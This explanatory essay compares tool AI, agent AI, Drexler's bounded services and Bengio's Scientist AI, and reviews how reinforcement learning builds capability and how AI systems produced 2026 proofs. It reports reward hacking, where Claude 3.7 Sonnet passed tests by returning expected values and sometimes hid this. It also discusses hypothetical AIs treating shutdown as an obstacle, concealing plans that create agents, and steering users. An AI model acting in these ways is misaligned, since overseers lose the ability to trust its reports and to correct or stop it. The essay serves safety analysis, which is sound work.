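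It also matters whose score V is. Gwern cites YouTube's switch from predicting the next video to using a reinforcement learning agent that considers the later effects of each recommendation. Its lead author called it YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years and said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". The agent was better by YouTube's measure, but a viewer might have preferred the earlier system.

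### Where language models got their abilities

Language models provide a large-scale test of Gwern's claim because developers train them in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text written by people, without choosing any actions. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs and receives a reward when it succeeds.

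Language models became broadly capable by learning to predict text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford AIGI, an AI governance research group at the University of Oxford, attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining, which taught the models something about nearly every subject people write about. Earlier systems trained by reinforcement learning excelled only at narrow tasks. DeepMind's superhuman Go player could not play noughts and crosses, and training the company's Atari system on one game usually made it harder to teach the system another.

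Oxford AIGI attributes the difference to how much a model can learn from each token. Late in pretraining, each token carries about three bits of new information. In reinforcement learning on a task that the model either passes or fails, a whole attempt yields at most one bit. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. At a million tokens per attempt, the gap is a hundred times wider. These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a bit about whether a proof worked is more useful than a bit about the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Still, the calculation suggests that a model would acquire general knowledge very slowly if it learned only by acting. Gwern agrees in part, calling reinforcement learning a "terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

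Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a stronger case for prediction in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor. The post tracks log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's data that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although Oxford AIGI had written in October 2025 that the era of scaling up pretraining was over.

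Those figures cannot separate the two sources of ability, since OpenAI was improving its reinforcement learning over the same years. Comparing GPT-4o with o3, an early "reasoning" model, separates them better. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024–present), nostalgebraist adds that the best models' scores on one capability index started rising about twice as fast when reasoning models appeared in 2024. Scores for Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same cause took effect there later.

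Some developers now use more computation to train models through practice than through prediction. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a programming agent whose post-training used more computation than the pretraining of its base model. Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold, and the agent improved most on difficult tasks.

Good prediction also makes practice more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small models on human chess games and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted well how it would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with longer pretraining improved faster. The same was true of a model trained on mathematics. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports the same relationship in a commercial programming agent.

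### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning might give a model new abilities, or only make it more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to find out which by giving the model, as it was before this training, many attempts at each problem. If it succeeds even once in 64 tries, it already had the ability in some sense.

Reinforcement learning on maths often adds little to what a model can already solve when given many tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that it raised one model's success rate on a single try by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries, although longer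 training did add a modest gain in reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that no later training can bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that more reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that a model could not previously do with any amount of computation. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used artificial problems to control what the models had already seen. They found real gains when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult but just within reach. The problems must be within reach because if every attempt fails, there is no success to reward. In *Curriculum Reinforcement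 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave hints on a few problems just beyond the model's reach, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the new way of solving them.

Tool use bears more directly on Gwern's claim. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested it by letting a small model search for information. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. The original model could solve 77 of 100 such questions within 64 tries. After reinforcement learning, it could solve 81. When it was trained instead to imitate expert solutions to the same practice questions, it could solve only 73. On maths without a search tool, the original model and the one trained by reinforcement learning both solved 84.

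Zhai and colleagues conclude that exploring for itself expanded what the model could do. The comparison with imitation supports this. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the one trained by imitation did not, and missed one that the other solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The gain over the original model is much less certain, because reinforcement learning led to five new questions solved and one lost, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

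On long tasks, greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 50 steps in a row only about once in 200 attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time will succeed more often than not. So even if reinforcement learning only makes models more consistent, Gwern is right that practice at acting produces systems that can do much more. But the actions in these experiments were lines of reasoning and searches of a fixed set of paragraphs, which required no authority to change anything in the world.

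### Long tasks and persistent goals

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that an AI that succeeds at long tasks will behave as though it wants things. A large, novel engineering project runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw. To finish it, an AI has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and return to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what the AI feels. A chess program does this on a small scale when it steers back toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

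Soares adds that an AI's target may differ from the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting good meals and warm nights, and they invented birth control. An AI that has the wrong target and is very good at overcoming obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

The first step is hard to deny, and Soares says it seems almost tautological. But people can supply some of the persistence. When a driver misses a turn, Google Maps calculates a new route, and the driver still reaches the chosen destination. A tool could likewise write a new plan each time people reported a setback. But this keeps people in charge only if they understand the plans they carry out.

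The claim that a persistent system will resist shutdown needs more evidence. A chess program pursues checkmate relentlessly but does nothing to stop its user from closing the window, because its moves affect only the board. This example is less reassuring for an agent that runs a company's servers, where a person who interrupts the work is one of the obstacles it encounters. The Anthropic agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem showed the persistence that Soares describes, but people had set their target.

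*Aren't AIs just tools?*, the book's online supplement, puts more weight on training. It argues that developers grow AIs by rewarding success, so they get whatever behaviour succeeds, and that AIs become more driven as they become more effective. One example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Nobody had asked it to cheat, and users reported that it sometimes hid what it had done. This is good evidence that rewarding outcomes can produce conduct that developers don't want, but taking a shortcut on a test is very different from pursuing a goal for months. According to Lorica, Anthropic has also warned that limits on pretraining would encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, despite its alignment problems.

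The supplement also says that companies are trying to make AI more agentic because customers and investors want it. This is true, but it slightly weakens the claim that AI becomes more agentic as it becomes more capable, since companies would not have to work so hard at something that happened automatically.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most mental tasks, has to be agentic. It concludes that superhuman performance may not strictly require agency. An oracle could in theory answer questions at a superintelligent level without pursuing goals of its own, and a "myopic" system that optimises only for immediate rewards might have less incentive to gather resources or preserve itself. The researchers still expect the most impactful systems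 to be fully autonomous agents, because there is economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight. This is a forecast about what people will build, and it leaves open what an oracle could learn.

The same report also offers Gwern some support. It suggests that going beyond human-level AI may require systems that form new concepts from raw sensor data and refine their understanding by interacting with the physical world. Training on text that people wrote might limit a model to human ideas, in which case prediction alone would eventually stop being enough. The report lists this possibility among its questions for further research.

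Genewein and colleagues also doubt that an oracle is free of agency. In their view, a language model that answers questions in a persistent world is an agent whose only actions are text. Even if it aims only to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to steer users toward questions with easy answers. Limiting the model to text does not remove that incentive.

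## Designs that answer questions without acting

Karnofsky's tool AI would work out the best action much as an agent does, but then display it instead of carrying it out. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting this difference. He had already sketched a short program for such a tool in a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. In words, the program runs like this:

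1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score that outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. When no actions remain, show the user the winner.

The tool's display would break the action into parts and show the predicted results at different times and under different assumptions. An agent could run the same program but carry out the action instead of displaying it. Tallinn asked whether someone could trivially turn the tool into an agent by adding a loop that acts on its predictions, and Karnofsky answered that they probably could. The extra safety therefore comes from the pause after the calculation, when a person can read the plan and reject it.

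### What the short program leaves out

Yudkowsky replied that the program is short because it leaves out the hard parts. It needs one component to understand the user's wishes, one to model the world, one to search for plans and one to explain the chosen plan. He called all four "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work.

Understanding the user's wishes is hard because people leave most of what they care about unsaid, and simple rules for scoring plans go wrong. If the program scores plans only by how good the outcome is, it may display a false prediction because believing it would lead people to do something beneficial. If it scores them by how happy the user ends up, a plan that persuades the user to take drugs scores well.

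Karnofsky expected engineers to build the model of the world by copying the brain's method of prediction onto faster hardware. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can find such short solutions by intuition, so people had to invent an algorithm that works quite differently from a brain. Yudkowsky argued that a tool that outdoes humanity on such problems would also have to do original research and write its own programs.

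The model must also contain things that the scoring rule can refer to. Yudkowsky's example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs a vast range of programs that could have produced its sensor readings, and those programs might describe the world in atoms or in terms that no person would recognise. To score a plan by its effect on a patient, someone would first have to work out which parts of each program represent the patient.

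No computer could search through every possible action, and even Google Maps skips most routes. A practical tool displays the best plan its shortcuts found. That plan depends on the search method as well as the scoring rule, so checking only the scoring rule misses part of what produced it.

A tool's recommendations also have to be explained to its user. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A designer might require plans that people can understand, but the program would then have to predict and score each plan's effect on the reader's mind. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a commenter's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that death is near and unavoidable, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient believes it and commits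 suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A rule that rewards giving users accurate beliefs would not count against this answer, because the forecast came true, though partly because the tool made it.

Karnofsky responded that ordinary software has often overcome the explanation problem. Google Maps doesn't reason as he does, yet it shows him a route he can assess. He and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and Yudkowsky thought people would struggle to say why it recommended anything. Karnofsky's intuition was that its builders had good interfaces for finding out, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had asked them.

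Parts of this exchange are out of date. Chatbots can now infer much of what an ordinary request leaves unsaid, and they acquired a broad model of the world from text without anyone copying a brain. They have improved less at explaining their recommendations, because a fluent explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer. Yudkowsky argued well that a powerful tool needs much of the same safety work as an agent, but he did not show that the two are equally dangerous. He also admitted that he had made little progress in specifying what people gain by having to approve an AI's suggestion.

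### Advice that nobody can follow

How much people gain from an AI's suggestion depends on whether they can check it. Yudkowsky imagined a tool that displays a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. No one could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein folds into the predicted shape, let alone that it would cure cancer.

A laboratory can still make the protein, examine its structure and test it on cells, then animals and eventually patients. People do not need to understand the tool's reasoning as long as they can test what it recommends, and a failed test does far less harm than a failed treatment given to everyone. Medicine has long worked this way. Surgeons relied on general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they caused unconsciousness.

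Some advice is even easier to check. Anyone can test a 20-move solution to a scrambled Rubik's Cube by making the moves, though hardly anyone could find one. Proofs that a computer can check are also much easier to verify than to find. For problems like these, people can use a tool far more intelligent than they are without having to trust it.

The difficulty is worst when people can test a plan only by carrying it out at full scale. Suppose a tool recommends releasing an engineered organism into the wild, or reorganising a country's economy over 20 years. A small trial may miss the effects that matter, and people may be unable to undo the full plan, so they would have to rely on the tool's own prediction. A person still approves the plan, but that approval offers very little protection if nobody has an independent way to find mistakes.

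### When the best plan is to build an agent

Even a tool that cannot act could recommend that people give it the ability to act, as AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents*. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence they have, the AI is also one of their resources. The best plans use those resources most effectively. Because the AI is unusually capable, the top plan for almost any goal will be to turn it into an agent with that goal. The argument gets stronger as the AI becomes more capable.

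The person reading the plan might not realize that it would create an agent. The plan could be a complicated project that produces an agent as a side effect, or it could involve copying the AI's software into a different design. Armstrong also describes a plan that leads people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which indirectly makes the tool an agent.

One objection in the discussion below the post is that a tool told to complete a limited task and stop should do just that, just as Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. The reply is that an instruction to suggest a plan and then stop puts no limit on what the plan contains. This seems right, but whether Armstrong's argument applies depends on which plans the tool searches. Google Maps searches only among routes, so "make me an agent" is never a candidate. A tool for open-ended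 research would have to search plans that involve writing and running software, and that software could be an agent.

The word "want" in the title is stronger than the argument needs, since the tool only has to rank an agent above the alternatives. Armstrong adds that the tool might conceal this part of the plan, depending on how people programmed its preferences, but concealment requires something further, such as a scoring rule that gives credit when people accept the plan. Without that, the tool may openly advise building an agent, and people can decline. They may not want to decline if Gwern is right that an agent can do anything a tool can. A further reply in the discussion concedes that the argument holds for a toy example and that nobody has shown how far it extends to real systems.

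### Many services in place of one mind

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both discussing a single, very general system. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned that model of advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and others develop new services. Together, they could do anything a general agent could, and they could improve quickly as AI took over more of AI research, without any single system rewriting itself or pursuing its own aims.

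Each service in Drexler's design has a limited purpose and limited time and resources. A service that drives a car acts on the world constantly, but its job ends when the passenger arrives. The design therefore permits a good deal of autonomy, in the sense of acting without step-by-step approval, but avoids an open-ended goal that spans all the tasks.

The obvious difficulty is work that no single service can do alone. A vaccine programme needs immunology, manufacturing, logistics and trial design, and a decision in one affects the others. Drexler's answer is that coordination can also be a service, with broad systems coordinating narrower ones as managers coordinate specialists in a company. One system might propose several plans for the vaccine programme, others might look for flaws in them, and people would choose among the plans that survived. A system can have the wide knowledge this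 planning requires without having wide-ranging goals.

This is convincing for a project that people can divide into stages, each with a recognisable product. It is less convincing when the work changes from hour to hour. If the coordinating service has to watch the results, reassign the other services and revise the plan for months without asking anyone, it is an agent, even if every component is bounded. People can usefully limit its budget and set a deadline, but they would still be supervising an agent, and dividing the work into services would not have removed the need for one.

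AI has also developed less like Drexler's collection than he might have hoped. Most commercial agents use one of a few general models, which can write code, translate and plan. Developers now separate tasks mainly through instructions and permissions, which they can change in an afternoon. Still, the large teams of agents that work on mathematical proofs divide their labour and check one another's results, so difficult work does not always require a single very capable system to direct everything.

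### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has proposed a Scientist AI that searches for the best explanation of the evidence, rather than for the action with the best outcome as Tool AI does. It answers questions by estimating how likely a statement is to be true. The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he led, describes a model that generates theories about the world and a second component that uses them to answer questions. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build the system, says in an overview that agency rests on intelligence, goals and the means to act. It plans to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

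Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a much more mathematical account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think two parts of training give current models goals that nobody specified. Training on human writing teaches a model to imitate people, including their drive to preserve themselves, and later training rewards it for outputs that evaluators like. Their design is meant to remove both sources.

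**Claims and facts.** Before training, software would convert every source into statements that can be true or false. It would record direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim that somebody made. For example, the Flat Earth Society has said that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The training data would record as a fact that the society said this, with the source and date, but the system would have to judge whether the claim is true.

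This distinction matters because a model that learns only what people write could do well by imitating them. Scientist AI must also estimate whether each claim is true, as part of explaining why somebody made it. If dozens of papers in several languages report that a compound has a certain property, the simplest explanation may be that it does. Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to explain the data better than a separate explanation for each author's claim would. They acknowledge that this assumption needs testing. They specify what the conversion software must achieve but give no finished method for it.

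**The Predictor.** The core of the system, called the Predictor, approximates what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior: the probabilities that result from starting with some initial beliefs and updating them on all the evidence. In symbols,

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D).

Here Q is the Predictor's answer to "how likely is y, given x?", P₀ is the initial beliefs, which favour simpler theories, and D is the training data. Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of lowering blood pressure under P₀, and a trial produces a result that is eight times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. The odds that it works rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%.

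The Predictor can answer directly, or a component called the Explainer can first propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor then gives each statement a probability and averages over several such sets. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about explanations, because the steps feed into the answer and people can read them. But people may still be unable to judge whether the steps are right. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the network could contain knowledge that never appears in words.

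The Predictor is described as "honest", meaning that its answers are calibrated and not chosen for their effects. It can still be wrong if the data are poor or it has too little computing power.

Training penalizes the Predictor only for departing from the posterior. Developers must not reward it for pleasing a user or bringing about a good result, or choose between saved versions based on what happened after people used them. They may add later events to a future version's training data, but only as ordinary records.

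The rule addresses Genewein and colleagues' worry that an oracle might try to make the world more predictable. A Predictor trained on fixed data gains nothing when the world becomes easier to predict. A business may find the rule difficult to keep, though, because releasing two versions and keeping the one customers preferred would break it.

Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict. If a trusted system gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast accurate, while a forecast of 5% might keep them calm and also prove accurate. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to account for the effects of releasing an answer. A forecast q is consistent if the Predictor would still give the probability q after accounting for the effect of announcing it. Both bank forecasts might be consistent, in which case something has to choose between them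 by their consequences. The design gives this choice to the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the Predictor, which would follow written rules that people can inspect, such as picking the forecast that leads to less harm.

**Withholding risky answers.** Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the Predictor as a guardrail. It asks how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer, and how likely if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds reaches a threshold α:

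log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about 0.70, while a rise from 10% to 11% is about 0.11. With α set at 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that caused the first rise and allow one that caused the second, although each adds one percentage point of risk. The scale makes the guardrail especially sensitive to answers that multiply the chance of a rare disaster.

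In Yudkowsky's medical example, the training rule would remove any reward for ending the disease by choosing a prognosis that leads to the patient's death. An honest prognosis could still drive a patient to suicide. The guardrail might catch that if its designers had listed suicide as a harm and the Predictor forecast the patient's reaction.

### What the safety bound proves

Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They fix some harm, such as the system's escape from human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem is

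P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

All possible Predictors can be sorted into narrow bands by how far they depart from the posterior. R is the largest share of any band that would be dangerous if the networks were randomly initialised and untrained. C is the greatest factor by which training increases the dangerous share of any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million at every stage of training.

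In the proof, the dangerous share of each band is at most R before training, and training multiplies that share by at most C. The overall probability after training is an average across the bands, so it cannot exceed C × R. As Bengio and colleagues say, the theorem is just algebra once one grants that C exists. It is useful only if C × R is small, and they argue for that only informally.

They argue that R is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 critical turns in each of 100 users' conversations, or 10,000 in all, to cause those users severe harm. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They argue that C should also be small because training never rewards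 harm and so should not favor the few dangerous Predictors.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues present the figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example is much less persuasive without it. Neural networks often make the same mistake in similar situations. If one Predictor in 1,000 wrongly believed that cutting vulnerable people off from their friends is harmless, that belief alone could cause a large share of the 10,000 errors. The dangerous share of Predictors would then be closer to one in 1,000 than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues argue that such systematic errors would tend to clash with the Predictor's other beliefs and so raise its training loss, but they grant that the calculation can fail if networks commonly vary in directions that produce harmful errors.

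Nobody can compute C or R directly. Researchers could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them would reveal little about the bands a useful Predictor would occupy.

The wider safety case needs further assumptions. The starting beliefs and data must be neutral, meaning that nobody has arranged them to produce a harmful result. The ideal posterior must also be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. Checking each answer doesn't ensure this, because many small risks can add up. For anyone who doubts the assumption about C, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe, the Predictor eventually is too. This doesn't show whether any particular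 Predictor that developers have the computing power to train is safe.

The theorem also measures danger by the harm that the evidence makes foreseeable. If the data do not suggest that a chemical is toxic, a Predictor that recommends it is not dangerous in this sense. The bound therefore does not cover harm from honest mistakes, nor does it cover harm from people who deliberately misuse accurate answers. Bengio and colleagues leave the effects of hostile queries and of interactions among several Predictors for later work.

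The bound also does not show that Scientist AI would perform as well as its rivals. Bengio and colleagues argue that it need not lose any predictive power, because it could reproduce a language model's next-word predictions if asked how likely each continuation of a text is, but they have not yet shown this in practice. The design excludes reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes in the world, and it does not start from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to do without much of the training that companies have already paid for. Fine-tuning an existing model on the new kind of data could provide early evidence, but the full safety argument would not cover the resulting model.

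### What LawZero has built

LawZero has funding and a detailed theory, but it has not yet shown the public a working Scientist AI. Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt published in November 2026. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to the excerpt.

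*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that the team had about 40 people in July and had not decided what it would eventually sell. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that other companies could attach to existing models. Staff also mentioned working with AI developers such as Cohere, and perhaps one day offering a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

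Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the system. LawZero (2026) also reported that Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September. One paper on LawZero's research page describes experiments on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, which could often tell which sentence researchers had tampered with inside the network. This bears on whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it doesn't test the Predictor. For now, both the case for Scientist AI and the objections about its cost and performance are theoretical.

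### How much benefit advice could deliver

If these designs worked as intended, they would deliver some benefits almost in full. A proof or an explanation is useful as soon as someone reads it. People would still have to make a new drug and run its trials, but the trials would take years under any design. A tool such as Karnofsky's would produce a research plan directly. Scientist AI would need something else to propose candidates, since a Predictor only estimates how promising each one is. For example, a separate program could generate 10,000 molecules, the Predictor could rank them, and a laboratory could test the top 20.

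Advice is much less useful for jobs such as booking travel or dosing insulin overnight, which people want done for them. Drexler's services are better suited to these jobs, and to mass production, because they are allowed to act within a fixed task. A Scientist AI could do the same only if somebody connected it to systems that act.

Its caution could also cause harm. The guardrail's mathematics treats silence as the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases in which silence is itself risky need separate analysis. Such cases are common in medicine, where a system that withholds an uncertain diagnosis may prevent a wrong treatment or delay the right one.

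Bengio and colleagues intend the Predictor to do more than advise. The scaffold may have an untrusted agent propose actions and use the Predictor to block the risky ones. The complete system can then be an agent even though the Predictor is not. It could search databases, run simulations and book laboratory equipment without asking a person each time, which would recover much of the speed lost in a purely advisory system. The system would need a safe fallback for blocked actions, and a Predictor good enough to foresee harms that a very capable agent might cause.

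Someone less careful could build an agent with almost no extra code by asking the Predictor how likely each of several actions is to achieve some goal, carrying out the most likely one, observing the result and asking again. This is Karnofsky's program with the last step changed, as Tallinn suggested in 2011. The goal would be in the loop around the Predictor, not in the Predictor itself, and the 2026 bound does not cover that loop. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to future work, and warn that training the Predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure toward hidden goals that the design is meant to remove.

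## How much autonomy recent discoveries needed

Scientist AI is still mainly a proposal, but other AI systems have already produced proofs, protein structures and drug candidates. People controlled these systems to very different degrees. One way to compare the cases is by who chose the problem, who directed the steps, who checked the result and who acted on it.

### Four proofs in 2026

In 2026, AI systems completed four famous proofs in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Two were formalisations, which translate a known human proof into code that a computer can check. One formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The other formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians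 use to describe symmetry. The company Axiom Math announced this computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), which describes the human proof as roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians.

The other two proofs were new mathematics. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture says that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot succeed with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth estimate.

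| Result | Who chose the problem | Who directed the steps | Who checked the result | Who acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, formalised in 11 days | Anthropic researchers | Dozens of Claude agents, with occasional instructions from one researcher | The proof checker Lean and two external checking programs | Anthropic published it |
| Classification of finite simple groups, formalised in 24 days | Axiom Math | Axiom's staff, directing dozens of agents | Lean | Axiom published it |
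| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, proved on the third day of a run | People: two computer scientists had posed it | The research system of the startup Physical Superintelligence | Lean, and human experts who read the proof | The company announced it |
| Riemann hypothesis, proved in about six weeks | The mathematician Levent Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude together | Lean and several independent checkers | Alpöge published it |

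The Fermat agents had more freedom than the other formalisation team. Anthropic describes the human mathematical input as occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. People wrote no mathematics and only one line of code, the statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents divided the rest into about 29,500 smaller theorems. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early.

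The agents also corrected one another's plans. On the fourth day, one agent noticed that a lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one) would take far longer than the few days another had estimated, because it depended on a result expected to take months. Other estimates were much too long. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving one major theorem, and the agents finished that evening. A manager who scheduled reviews around these estimates would have had to reschedule repeatedly.

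People contributed more through how they organised the work. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had built with collaborators. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory where some of them work, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents used the tree to see which results depended on which and to choose what to prove next. They could also follow an argument that Wiles and others had already worked out, and they adapted 106 files from earlier human projects.

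Axiom's staff were more involved. They gave their agents an initial blueprint based on 139 papers and books. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The project still had to depart from the published route in one place, because it exposed a problem in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Closer direction did not obviously slow the work. Axiom's project produced about 1.8 million lines of code a day, and Anthropic's about 1.2 million. But lines of code are a crude measure of progress, and the two teams used different systems on different theorems.

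*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that Physical Superintelligence's system ran a non-public Anthropic model to work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Scott Aaronson (2026), who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. The system did the search and people could still follow the result, which is close to what advocates of tool AI hope for, except that the system searched as an agent.

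Alpöge had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested one of the decisive choices, the length of a chain of mathematical constructions.

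An earlier attempt had much less human guidance. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points where a function equals zero all lie on one line. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it raised the share of those points proven to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude used 60 sub-agents, went through 650 failed ideas and received little more than encouragement from people.

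Alpöge may have made the difference in November, but the model may also have improved. Mowshowitz notes that the timeline of the successful proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced in October. The August attempt shows that a system working almost alone can produce new mathematics even when it misses its main target.

### Why a proof checker permits long unsupervised runs

All four proofs rely on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. Someone writes a proof as code, with no step left out, and a small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms or from results already proved. The kernel checks the code in the same way whether a professor or an AI wrote it, so people who trust the kernel don't have to trust the author.

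Lean makes it much less risky to leave agents alone because it rejects a faulty step as soon as an agent submits it. The agent loses only the time it spent on that step, whereas in most work a mistake can ruin everything built on it before a reviewer catches it. Agents can therefore try thousands of bad ideas without any of them ending up in the finished proof.

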